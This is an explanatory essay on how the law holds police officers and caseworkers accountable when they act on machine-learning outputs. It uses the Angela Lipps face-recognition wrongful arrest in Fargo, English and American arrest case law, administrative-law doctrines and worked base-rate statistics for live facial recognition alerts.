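# Accountability of officers who act on the outputs of machine-learning models

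## Officers, models and the idea of accountability

Public officials increasingly see the output of a machine-learning model before making decisions about people. A police officer may have a face match, a benefits caseworker a fraud score, a border official an alert, and a prison official a risk rating. All of them are officers in the broad sense of public officials with legal power to decide about a person. The legal tests for using that power mostly concern what the officer personally suspected, believed or was satisfied of. The officer should also be accountable, which means having to explain and justify the decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. It is less clear what that explanation should contain, or who should give it, when part of the grounds came from a computer system that the officer did not build and usually cannot inspect.

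### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In the spring of 2025 a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case. They ran a photograph through Clearview AI, a commercial face recognition product that searches billions of pictures from the internet, and the search pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who lived more than 1,000 miles away and says she had never been to North Dakota.

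Fargo police sent their file to the State's Attorney, the county prosecutor, on 2 June, according to the police timeline in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026). On 1 July the prosecutor charged Lipps and a judge signed a warrant for her arrest. Officers arrested her in Tennessee on 14 July, and she was in jail there until late October, when North Dakota took custody of her. Her court-appointed lawyer then found bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. On 23 December the detective, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. She had lost her home and her car by the time the jail released her the next day.

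News reports say Lipps spent five or six months in jail; she was released 163 days after her arrest. It is debatable how many of those days were due to the Fargo warrant. Lipps herself says in her lawsuit that Tennessee held her while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. Fargo police told CNN that they could not determine whether the probation matter or a fight over extradition explained the delay (Sottile, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). Fargo also maintains that it did not know she was in custody until 5 December, but her lawyers say they have seen a 14 July email that told various North Dakota law enforcement personnel of the arrest.

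Accounts of each police department's role also conflict, partly because Fargo changed its own. Fargo first said that its detectives had used a tool belonging to the state intelligence centre, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. In mid-March 2026 its police chief, Dave Zibolski, was still defending the process and its "checks and balances" in Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026). A week later he admitted errors, explaining in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that West Fargo had searched the photograph on a fake ID and that Fargo's detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the bank surveillance pictures. West Fargo's chief said in WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case* that his department shared the result at Fargo's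 request and that any referral for charges was Fargo's alone. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, by the law professor Vagle, attributes the admissions of error to West Fargo, but the CNN report it cites attributes them to Fargo's chief. The best reading of the record is that West Fargo ran the search and Fargo built the criminal case.

The mix-up over photographs matters because a search on the ID photograph could at best identify the person pictured on the card. The detective needed to know who had stood at the bank counter, and a fraudster can carry a card with somebody else's face on it. So even if the software had worked as intended, the arrest would still have been a mistake.

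The detective's next steps are the least settled part of the case. PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months* reports that he wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Her public defender, Jay Greenwood, told KFGO that the police did some cross-checking through Facebook and that "it kind of ended at that". Zibolski spoke of additional investigative steps independent of AI, but CNN could not establish what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. West Fargo police had the same search result but charged nobody in their own fraud case because they did not have enough evidence. The two cases may have differed in other ways, but the search result did not oblige police to seek a warrant.

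Lipps sued the City of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the warrant, in federal court on 15 September 2026, asking for $10 million. She claims that Heck lacked probable cause and did not investigate properly, and that the department failed to train and supervise its officers. She does not accuse Heck of running the face search himself, as ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) points out. Her five counts include malicious prosecution. Her lawyer told Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*, that nobody has formally cleared her. The prosecutor dropped the charges "without prejudice" and so could bring them again. Fargo denies all her allegations and wants the court to dismiss her suit *with* prejudice, which would end it for good. The court had not ruled when Electric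 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported this on 2 December 2026.

### The links in the chain

Several people and organisations were involved in the steps that led from the photograph to the jail cell, and most had reason to think someone else was doing the checking.

The system produced a candidate. Its vendor, Clearview, sells it on the understanding that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required" (quoted by Vagle). This puts the burden of corroboration on the officer. The officer, Heck, took the file to the prosecutor. No supervisor appears to have stopped it, and Zibolski conceded in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) that a unit commander might have told the detectives to try other steps first. The prosecutor and then the judge reviewed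 the case for probable cause. Zibolski at first cited those reviews to defend the whole process, telling reporters, "This is the criminal justice system at work".

The defence that three people looked at the case is weaker than it sounds, because the prosecutor and the judge depended on what the detective had gathered. If the detectives were mistaken about which picture West Fargo had searched, the judge could not have learned of the mistake from their paperwork. Reviewers catch errors when they have information or suspicions that the first decision-maker lacked.

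The department is the last party to consider. Zibolski said that Fargo's leadership had not known that West Fargo had bought its own system and would not have allowed its use. Nobody had given the detective rules for the situation, which excuses him a little and counts against the department. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) supplied rules on 25 March 2026. Detectives may now send images only to approved state or federal centres. They should submit every image from an incident, and they must review the case with a supervisor before it reaches a prosecutor.

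### Accountability, and three things close to it

In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, narrowly defined accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum" in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) applies this definition to algorithms in government. The actor might be one officer or a whole agency, and the forum might be a court, a parliamentary committee, an ombudsman or the press.

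Busuioc divides accountability into information, explanation and consequences, each of which can fail separately. Openness is not enough, because a forum that can see everything but cannot question or sanction anyone holds nobody to account. In Fargo, the problems began with information. Zibolski did not learn which photograph West Fargo had searched until 19 March 2026, more than eight months after the judge signed the warrant. The public explanation went through several versions. As for consequences, by the end of that month the department had changed its rules and was still considering whether to discipline anyone.

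Accountability is easily confused with causal responsibility, which concerns only whose acts contributed to the outcome. The forger, the West Fargo investigator, the detective and the judge all contributed here. The software did too, but a court cannot summon software and ask it to justify itself. Busuioc therefore treats the actors as human throughout, whether they build, buy or use the system.

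Liability is the legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying damages, and it can exist with or without accountability. Fargo's mayor said in March that the city had contacted its insurance carrier. An insurer could pay Lipps a settlement without anyone having explained, under questioning, why the detective thought he had enough evidence. An officer could also give a complete account in court and owe nothing, because the American doctrine of qualified immunity shields officials from many claims for damages.

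Blame is a moral judgment on a person, based on what they knew and could have done. An officer who checked carefully, wrote down the reasons and still arrested the wrong woman owes her an explanation, but it would be harsh to blame the officer. Distinguishing blame from the duty to explain helps prevent the common mistake of thinking that an officer who could not have known has nothing to explain.

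### What the model hands the officer

An algorithm is a sequence of rules that a computer follows. People write the rules of a conventional program, but in machine learning the computer derives them from examples. For example, a benefits agency might have records of past claims, some of which its investigators found to be fraudulent. A learning algorithm adjusts the weight it gives to each feature of a claim, such as a change of address or a jump in income, until its predictions fit the known results as closely as possible. The agency then runs the resulting model on new claims. The model can treat a change of address as a sign of fraud even if nobody at the agency ever decided that it was one.

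The model usually outputs a score for how strongly the new case resembles the pattern in the old ones. The system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. If scores run from 0 to 100 and the threshold is 80, a claim that scores 81 appears as an alert on a caseworker's screen and one that scores 79 does not. Whoever set the threshold made a policy choice, because lowering it to 70 would catch more fraud but also flag more honest people. The caseworker who receives the alert may know nothing about that choice.

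Face recognition software converts the submitted picture, which police call the probe image, into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for the faces in a database, and returns the closest. A "match" is therefore a face that was similar enough to the probe image, or more similar than the rest, and a search can return one even when the person pictured is not in the database. Under Fargo's new policy, which reflects this, officers must treat a result as an investigative lead only and may not use it as the sole basis for an arrest or for establishing probable cause.

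All of this is decision support, in which a model advises and an officer decides. A fully automated decision involves no officer, as when a system stops a benefit payment by itself. Busuioc found that decision support is the more common of the two in government, and European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But when an officer is involved, someone has to account for two things instead of one: how the system arrived at its output and what the officer made of it. The distinction between advice and automation also becomes less clear in practice if officers accept whatever the system outputs, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

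Vagle argues that AI tools can let police avoid accountability, because nobody can see how the software reached its answer and because officers defer to it. The Lipps case supports the point about deference better than the point about opacity. An expert on Clearview's algorithm could not have saved her, but a phone call to ask which photograph West Fargo had used, or a look at her bank records, might have.

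### How sure an officer has to be

Lawyers usually keep the phrase "standard of proof" for trials. In a broader sense it covers how convinced any decision-maker must be before acting, and the standards then form a ladder:

- **Reasonable suspicion:** a suspicion with grounds that the officer can state and others can judge; in the United States it permits a brief stop.
- **Probable cause:** the US standard for arrests and warrants, a fair probability, on all the facts known, that the person committed the offence.
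- **Balance of probabilities:** more likely than not, the ordinary standard in civil cases (Americans call it preponderance of the evidence).
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** a high probability, which US courts require for some grave civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights.
- **Proof beyond reasonable doubt:** the standard for a criminal conviction.

The two lowest standards let the police act while the facts are still uncertain, so an officer can meet them and still turn out to be wrong. Lipps's innocence therefore does not settle her case against Heck. A court will ask whether the information he had when he requested the warrant amounted to probable cause. These legal standards also have no fixed relation to a model's alert threshold, and an engineer who sets that threshold at 80 out of 100 has not decided what a judge should count as a fair probability.

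The Fargo case illustrates what it takes for an officer who acts on a model's output to remain answerable for the decision. The detective would have had to know what West Fargo had put into the search as well as what came out. He would have needed his own reason to place a Tennessee woman at a North Dakota bank, and a written record of it that a supervisor or a judge could test. Somebody with the power to refuse the warrant would have had to ask him about it in June 2025, while Lipps was still at home.

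## What the law requires of the officer in person

Most legal powers over people depend on somebody's state of mind. A constable may arrest a person whom he "has reasonable grounds for suspecting", and a benefits caseworker may have to be satisfied that a claimant broke the rules. Legislators and judges settled most of this wording when only people could suspect anything or be satisfied of it. They did foresee that an officer might act on somebody else's word, and English judges have spent decades on that problem because people kept suing over arrests that officers had made on orders.

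### A suspicion of the officer's own

In England and Wales, a constable normally needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to search someone in the street for drugs or a knife. The Home Office's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) – Code A* (2023), the code of practice for these searches, divides the test into two parts. First, the officer must really suspect, "in their own mind", that the search will turn up the object. Second, the suspicion must have an objective basis in facts, information or intelligence, so that a reasonable person with the same material could reach the same conclusion. The Scottish Government's consultation on a revised code, *Use of stop and search*, which closed in May 2026, also sets out the test in two parts.

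The officer must both suspect the person and have grounds for the suspicion. A constable who searches a man only because the sergeant wants more searches has no suspicion, even if there were good grounds for one. A strong feeling about the man is a suspicion, but under Code A it never counts if the constable cannot justify it to an objective observer. The code also bars officers from relying on race, age, a known previous conviction or a generalisation about which groups commit crime, even in combination with other factors, unless the police have a description of a suspect. The officer must have the grounds before the stop, because questions during it cannot supply them.

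For arrests, the courts use three questions that Lord Justice Woolf posed in *Castorina v Chief Constable of Surrey* (1988). The Court of Appeal's *Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis v Raissi* (2008) sets them out in full:

1. Did the arresting officer suspect that the person was guilty of the offence? This is a question of fact about the officer's state of mind.
2. If so, was there reasonable cause for the suspicion? The judge decides this objectively.
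3. If so, did the officer exercise the discretion to arrest lawfully, which in practice means not irrationally?

The bar at the second question is low, and hearsay can be enough to clear it.

The leading case on whose suspicion counts in an arrest is the House of Lords' *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996). On 28 December 1985, an inspector in Londonderry briefed officers on an operation to search houses and arrest people over a terrorist murder. One of the officers, Detective Constable Stewart, arrested Gerard O'Hara that morning. The police released O'Hara without charge on 13 January, and he sued. Stewart gave little evidence about the briefing, and O'Hara's barrister chose for tactical reasons not to question him about it. The trial judge inferred that the inspector must have given enough detail to justify suspicion, and the Lords let that finding stand.

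The chief constable's barrister had also argued that a superior's order to arrest was enough by itself. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Everyone accepted that a constable could not arrest on a bare request from a colleague of equal rank, and Lord Steyn could not see why a superior's rank changed that. Parliament had given the power to the constable and made the constable answerable for using it. So an arrest is unlawful if the arresting officer lacks grounds, even when another officer has ample grounds. Lord Steyn conceded that there was a strong argument for letting officers rely on what their colleagues knew, but he thought the wording of the statute ruled it out.

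Lord Hope said the court should go by the arresting officer's own account of the information he had, according to The Irish Times' *Arresting officer must have formed genuine suspicion in his own mind*. The court then asks whether a reasonable man with that information would have been suspicious. The information can be second-hand or anonymous.

These requirements depend on the words "reasonable grounds". An older Northern Irish statute, without those words, let a constable arrest anyone "whom he suspects of being a terrorist". In *McKee* (1984) the House of Lords held that a superior officer's order could supply that suspicion, and that the constable did not have to ask what the order was based on.

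O'Hara took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, where his complaint about the arrest itself also failed. The judgment, *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001), records that four informants had independently told the police that he was implicated in the murder. The police may well have had good grounds for suspicion, but under the Lords' rule those grounds could not have made the arrest lawful if nobody had passed any of them on to Stewart.

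Later courts have applied the rule strictly. Police arrested Mohamed Raissi on suspicion of terrorism ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and held him for four and a half days. The trial judge found that the arresting detective lacked reasonable grounds. He added that it would not help an officer to say that his superior "probably did have other information justifying the arrest", and the Court of Appeal agreed.

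Police can easily break the rule. Doing so makes an arrest unlawful, but they may owe only nominal damages. In *Parker v Chief Constable Essex Police* (2018), Essex detectives had planned to arrest the entertainer Michael Parker, better known as Michael Barrymore, over a death at his home. The detective who knew the evidence got stuck in traffic, so a surveillance officer who did not know it made the arrest. Prosecutors never charged Parker, and the police eventually admitted that the arrest was unlawful. He claimed about £2.4 million in damages, but the Court of Appeal held that he should get only a nominal sum, because officers who understood the law would have arrested him lawfully, either by waiting for the detective or by briefing her stand-in properly.

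### When the briefing comes from a machine

Nothing in *O'Hara* requires the officer's informant to be human. The nearest precedent is *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire Police* (2001). A patrol stopped a car with a damaged windscreen, and a routine check on the police computer brought up a warning that the occupant might have a gun. Officers arrested and handcuffed the passenger, found no weapon and let him go. The trial judge awarded him £10,000 because nobody had shown that the officer who made the computer entry had reasonable grounds for it. The Court of Appeal reversed this. According to the Law Gazette's *Tort* report, it held that the police did not have to show those grounds, that the test was whether the arresting officer had acted reasonably on the information he received, and that a computer entry would usually be enough, depending on the circumstances.

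The court repeated that an arresting officer can never be a "mere conduit" for someone else. But it saw no reason why a tip from a member of the public that can justify an arrest should stop doing so once it is entered on the computer.

That reasoning assumes that someone at the start of the chain had some information and recorded it. A model can give a high risk score to a man nobody has suspected of anything, in which case there is no tip to pass on. The comparison works better for a face match against a police watchlist, because an officer had a reason to put the wanted man's photograph on the list and the software only matches a passer-by to that photograph.

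Suppose a constable receives her briefing from a model instead of an inspector. If her handset shows only an instruction to stop the man in the red coat, she has an order without grounds, which is insufficient under *O'Hara*. If it shows the match, the photograph and the offence, she has information that she, and later a court, can weigh. She cannot rely on the features that the software used to calculate its score, however good they are, because she does not know what they were. They are like the evidence in Lord Steyn's example that a colleague has but never passes on. Nor can she argue that the system's output probably had a solid basis, which is the argument that failed in *Raissi*.

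*Raissi* and *Hough* are consistent, although they may seem to conflict. In *Hough*, the warning was enough on its face, and the officer did not need to prove what lay behind it. The officer in *Raissi* had a briefing that was not enough on its face, and could not make up for that by assuming that more information existed. Much therefore depends on the information in the alert itself.

The strength of an officer's grounds also depends on what she knows about the system, since Lord Hope said that the source of the information and its context count. A constable who has seen the last ten alerts turn out wrong has weaker grounds than one who has seen nine out of ten turn out right, even if their screens are identical. Lord Hope also said that an officer "must first have equipped himself with sufficient information", and an officer who knows nothing about a system's record can say little when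 a court asks why she trusted it. A force would therefore probably gain little by keeping its officers ignorant of the error rate, even if a court considers only what was in the officer's mind.

The rule about personal suspicion causes problems in two ordinary situations. In the first, an operator sees the alert and radios a constable to stop someone. Unless the operator passes on the reasons, the constable is in the same position as the surveillance officer who arrested Parker. In the second, a force tells its officers to stop everyone the system flags, and a constable obeys even though she thinks the alert is wrong. She has no genuine suspicion, so the search is unlawful even if the alert was good. An officer who believes every alert meets the first half of the test, genuine suspicion, so the argument will be about whether a score can satisfy the second half.

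### The American test

Under US law, whether a stop is justified depends more on the facts the officer had than on what the officer believed. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past the same shop window, about a dozen times between them, and confer with a third. He suspected that they were planning a robbery, patted them down and found two guns. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that to justify a stop, an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" which, together with rational inferences from them, warrant the intrusion. A judge then decides whether those facts would have persuaded a person of reasonable caution that the intrusion was appropriate. The Court said that the officer's good faith is not enough.

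*Illinois v. Gates* (1983) concerned probable cause, the higher standard required for arrests and warrants. Police in Illinois had received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of bringing drugs from Florida. Under the earlier test, a judge had to find separately that an informant was truthful and that he had a proper basis for his knowledge, requirements an anonymous letter could hardly meet. The Court replaced this test with one based on the totality of the circumstances, in which strength on one point can make up for weakness on another. The police had confirmed much of the travel the letter predicted, which was enough to establish probable cause. The Court also warned that a magistrate issuing a warrant must not merely ratify "the bare conclusions of others".

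The Supreme Court has declined to say what probability amounts to probable cause, though anyone who works with scores will want a number. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer stopped a car with three men in it and found cash in the glove compartment and cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the men would say whose it was, so he arrested all three. Maryland's highest court thought this was not enough to arrest Pringle, the front-seat passenger. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, and said probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages".

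In *Pringle*, the Court reasoned that the three men were probably acting together, which would make the chance of guilt for each of them much higher than one in three. It also insisted that the belief in guilt be particular to the person arrested. The case therefore does not establish that a one-in-three chance is sufficient.

In *Devenpeck v. Alford* (2004), the Court made explicit that the test is objective, holding that an arresting officer's state of mind is irrelevant to probable cause, except for the facts that he knows. Whether an American arrest was lawful therefore depends on the strength of those facts, not on whether the officer sincerely believed the machine or had private doubts. In England the same doubts would defeat the arrest at *Castorina*'s first question. Under the American test, the Fargo detective's honest belief that Angela Lipps was the woman at the bank would not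 settle, in her lawsuit, whether he had probable cause.

American courts also treat second-hand information differently. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), police had stopped a driver because of a "wanted" flyer from a neighbouring department. The Supreme Court held that officers may rely on such a flyer only if the department that issued it had reasonable suspicion based on articulable facts. The English court in *Hough* refused to make a similar enquiry. If a model produced the alert, the English approach would concentrate on what the officer could reasonably conclude from it, while the American approach would lead a court to examine what basis the system's operators had for it.

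### Civilian officers: dictation, fettering and delegation

Administrative law governs caseworkers and licensing officials. A court reviewing one of their decisions asks, among other things, whether the person who held the power actually exercised it, not whether the decision was right. Oswald (2018), in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, argued that these rules, which judges developed for human decisions, can guide the use of algorithms if lawyers reinterpret them. Cobbe (2019), in *Administrative law and the machines of government*, found no clear understanding of how English administrative law would apply to machine learning, and set out the questions that a reviewing court should ask.

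The rule against acting under dictation bars an official from signing a decision that somebody else has really made. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister could consult his colleague but had let him decide. A caseworker who signs a rejection of every claim that a model marks as high risk has arguably done the same.

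Officers fetter their discretion when they apply a policy too rigidly. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a ministry that gave grants for new equipment refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could have such a policy as long as it would still listen to an applicant with something new to say. An alert threshold can work as a policy of this kind. An agency could probably investigate every claim that scores above 80, but it would be open to legal challenge if its caseworkers could not depart from the score when a claimant had a good explanation. It is less certain how far the courts require officers to listen. Williams, in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes a spectrum in which some judges give policies less weight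 than *British Oxygen* would allow and others let officers apply them fairly automatically.

The rule against unauthorised delegation stops a public body from giving away a power that Parliament conferred on it. Cobbe cites two cinema cases that show the rule's limits. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a council had licensed a cinema on condition that it show only films passed by the British Board of Film Censors. The court held the condition invalid because it handed the council's power to the Board. In *Mills v London County Council* (1925), the court accepted a very similar condition that allowed the council to consent to a film the Board had not passed. An agency that buys a model and gives an officer the power to override it can rely on the same distinction, but its argument may be weaker than it appears if the officer never uses that power.

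Ministers cannot decide everything themselves, so under the *Carltona* principle of 1943 their officials may use their powers for them, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result. Software is not an official, and Parliament has sometimes legislated for it specifically, as in the Social Security Act 1998, which allows certain benefit decisions to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Without such legislation, the position is unclear. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that the rule against delegation has become so permissive that it no longer does much to keep decisions with the people meant to make them, and that it has serious difficulty accommodating algorithms.

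One difficulty is that these rules apply to an identifiable decision by an identifiable official. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) describes a concern in the legal literature that discretion is moving from frontline officials to the people who design and configure the system, before any individual case arises. A caseworker might then exercise what little discretion she has left faultlessly, even though the important choices had already been made for her. Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in a speech, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), that when an authority cannot explain how a system made or helped make a decision, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human official. The speech does not bind any court, but its approach would put the burden of a system's opacity on the agency that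 chose it.

### Whether a decision needs a mind

An Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), tested how far the law requires human thought. Pintarich owed tax and a large amount of interest. A tax official entered information into a system that generated letters from a template, and the official did not check the letter it produced. According to the letter, Pintarich could settle the debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that it had never decided to waive the remaining interest and that he still owed it.

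The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter did not express a decision and Pintarich could not hold the tax office to it.

Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional", and thought the legal idea of a decision had to adapt as governments changed how they make them. He also thought it would undermine confidence in public administration if an agency could send someone a letter that looked like a decision and later disown it on the ground that nobody had thought about it.

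The dissent's practical argument is stronger. In *Pintarich*, the absence of a human mental process protected the government, although human involvement is usually thought of as a protection for the citizen. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) describes a gap between the majority's definition of a decision and agencies that act with little or no human input, because a court that reviews "decisions" may find none to review. However, the letter in *Pintarich* came from a simple template and did not reflect what the official intended. An officer who reads a model's recommendation and clicks "accept" has gone through some mental process, however brief, and *Pintarich* does not settle how much is enough.

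### Judging an asylum seeker's age

Some standards refer even more directly to human perception. When an asylum seeker without documents says he is under 18, British immigration officers may have to decide on the spot whether to treat him as a child. Under Home Office policy, they may treat him as an adult if his physical appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggests" that he is significantly over 18. Two officers have to reach that view separately. If in doubt, they should treat him as a child until social workers can assess him properly.

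The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that this policy was unlawful because it did not warn officers clearly enough how unreliable appearance is. The Home Office temporarily raised the figure to 25. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *BF (Eritrea)* in 2021, and the Home Office went back to "significantly over 18", which was still the wording in its guidance in 2025.

Under this wording, the officer must have a very strong impression that the person is well over 18. An officer who was only mildly confident that a man was 30 would not meet this test, and neither would one who was certain that he was 18 and a half.

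In July 2025 the minister for border security and asylum, Angela Eagle, told Parliament that the Home Office would pursue facial age estimation, in which a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a person's age from their face. She said it could be part of the system during 2026, subject to further testing. Such a model produces a number, perhaps with a margin of error, and takes no account of demeanour. An officer who adopted an estimate of 22 without forming a view of the person in front of her would not have applied the test as worded.

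The Home Office could deal with that by changing the wording, since this is a departmental policy and not an Act of Parliament. For example, it could tell officers to treat anyone the software puts above a certain age as an adult. It would then have to show that the new rule left officers free to listen to a boy who said the software was wrong.

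## What a score or a match says about one person

An officer needs to know what share of a system's alerts turn out to be right. Vendors and police forces usually publish the system's accuracy instead, which testers measure by running it on people whose identity they already know and counting how often it gets them right. The officer starts with the system's output and has to judge whether it has identified the person correctly. To do that, she needs both the accuracy and the base rate, which here means how common wanted people are among everyone the cameras check.

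### From an alert to a probability

Suppose police scan 50,000 faces in a shopping street against a watchlist (the figures are invented). The system detects 90% of the people on the list who walk past, and it raises a false alert for one in 10,000 other people. If ten people on the list walk past, the system will detect nine of them on average. The other 49,990 people will set off about five false alerts. So about nine out of 14 alerts are right, or 64%.

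If only one person on the list walks past, the expected number of correct alerts falls to 0.9. There are still about five false alerts, so only about 15% of alerts are right, even though the software and its accuracy have not changed.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the general method. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

**odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

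The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if she has the right person, divided by the probability of seeing it if she has the wrong one. For the alert, it is 90% divided by 0.01%, or 9,000. With ten wanted people in the street, the odds that a random passer-by is one of them are about 1 to 5,000. Multiplying those odds by 9,000 gives 1.8 to 1, or a 64% probability that the alert is right. With one wanted person, the alert raises the odds from about 1 to 50,000 to 0.18 to 1, or a 15% probability.

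The alert is strong evidence in both cases. Even in the second, it raises the chance that someone is the wanted person from 1 in 50,000 to 15%. But at 15%, most of the people the officer stops will still be the wrong ones. Whether any percentage can justify suspicion of a particular individual is a separate question.

### Live alerts on the street

A police force cannot know how many wanted people walked past its cameras, but it can count how many of its alerts were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003% for London between September 2024 and September 2025, based on ten false alerts from more than three million faces. This is the rate per face scanned, whereas an officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that are false.

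The same deployments led to 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 962 of 972 alerts were right, or roughly 99%. That is very good, but it also means that up to one alert in 100 was wrong, a rate some 3,000 times higher than the published one. The force says it arrested nobody because of a false alert, and that officers stopped six of the ten people wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes.

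A British Transport Police trial at London railway stations has had very different results. By June 2026, its cameras had scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the count had passed 500,000 faces by late September, still with one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. These figures are interim because the force extended the trial to November, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

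By comparison, about 470,000 people passed the Metropolitan Police's fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, in six months, and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The two forces may have used different watchlists and settings, so the base rate probably doesn't fully explain the difference in results. The rail system's false alert rate was excellent, at about one per 500,000 faces scanned, but knowing this would have given an officer at the station almost no help in deciding whether to believe the alert.

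In a five-month trial that ended in October 2026, Western Australia's police scanned 1,380,882 faces, had nine incorrect alerts and reported an error rate of 0.00065%, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the calculation. The police also said alerts led to 122 arrests, conversations with 146 registered sex offenders and ten welfare checks. If those groups do not overlap, about 3% of alerts were wrong. The police commissioner said officers approached the person in all nine cases but made no arrests.

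Even the share of alerts that are false depends on how a force classifies alerts that nobody checked. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) has separate columns for "confirmed" and "unconfirmed" true alerts. On 12 December 2025 the force scanned 40,766 faces in Manchester city centre and recorded 13 confirmed true alerts, two unconfirmed true alerts and a false alert rate of zero. If both unconfirmed alerts were wrong, 13% of that day's alerts were false. The force made one arrest that day, so a correct alert does not necessarily lead to an arrest.

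### Similarity scores and thresholds

Figures from street deployments also leave out the wanted people the system missed. To count those, testers have to send known people past the cameras. In 2022 researchers placed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, in the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Most walked past the cameras about ten times. Testers ran the saved video through a newer commercial system for the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). They searched it once against a watchlist that included the volunteers, to count detections, and once against a watchlist without them, to count false alerts.

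Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55, which is a point on the manufacturer's own scale of similarity, not a 55% chance that two pictures show the same person. To interpret it, an officer needs to know how often pictures of the same person, and pictures of different people, score at least 55. Raising the threshold by 3.5 points on this scale roughly halves the false alerts.

The first three columns below give the laboratory's results, including its estimated false alert rates for a watchlist of 18,000 pictures. The last column applies these results to the invented street, where ten of the 50,000 people are wanted.

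| Threshold | Wanted people detected | False alerts among other people | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 1 in 830 | 13% |
| 50 | 92% | 1 in 1,900 | 26% |
| 55 | 89% | 1 in 5,700 | 50% |
| 60 | 87% | 1 in 20,000 | 78% |

In this street, raising the threshold from 45 to 60 misses less than one additional wanted person on average and removes most of the false alerts. Kotsoglou and Oswald (2020), in *The long arm of the algorithm*, note that manufacturers can choose the default threshold and users can change it. They doubt whether an officer could then treat the output as an objective ground for suspicion. Being able to choose the threshold does not necessarily make an alert unreliable, but an officer who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether the first or the last row of the table applies to the alert.

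The length of the watchlist also matters, because every extra picture is another chance for a stranger to look similar. The laboratory estimates that cutting the list from 18,000 pictures to 1,800 would reduce false alerts tenfold, to about one in 57,000. But if the force shortened the list at random, it would also remove about nine in ten of the wanted people who might walk past, so the share of alerts that are correct would stay much the same. A shorter list raises that share if it keeps the people who are likely to be in the area.

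These false alert rates are less certain than they look. The rate for threshold 55 is based on seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras, and those seven involved only three of the volunteers. The laboratory used a list of about 180,000 pictures to get even that many, then scaled the result down.

### When a score is a probability

Some models output what looks like a probability, such as an 80% chance that a benefit claim is fraudulent. An 80% score is calibrated if about 80% of the claims that receive it are fraudulent. The agency can check this by investigating a random sample of claims at each score. Checking only the claims that caseworkers chose to investigate is unreliable, since they probably chose the suspicious ones.

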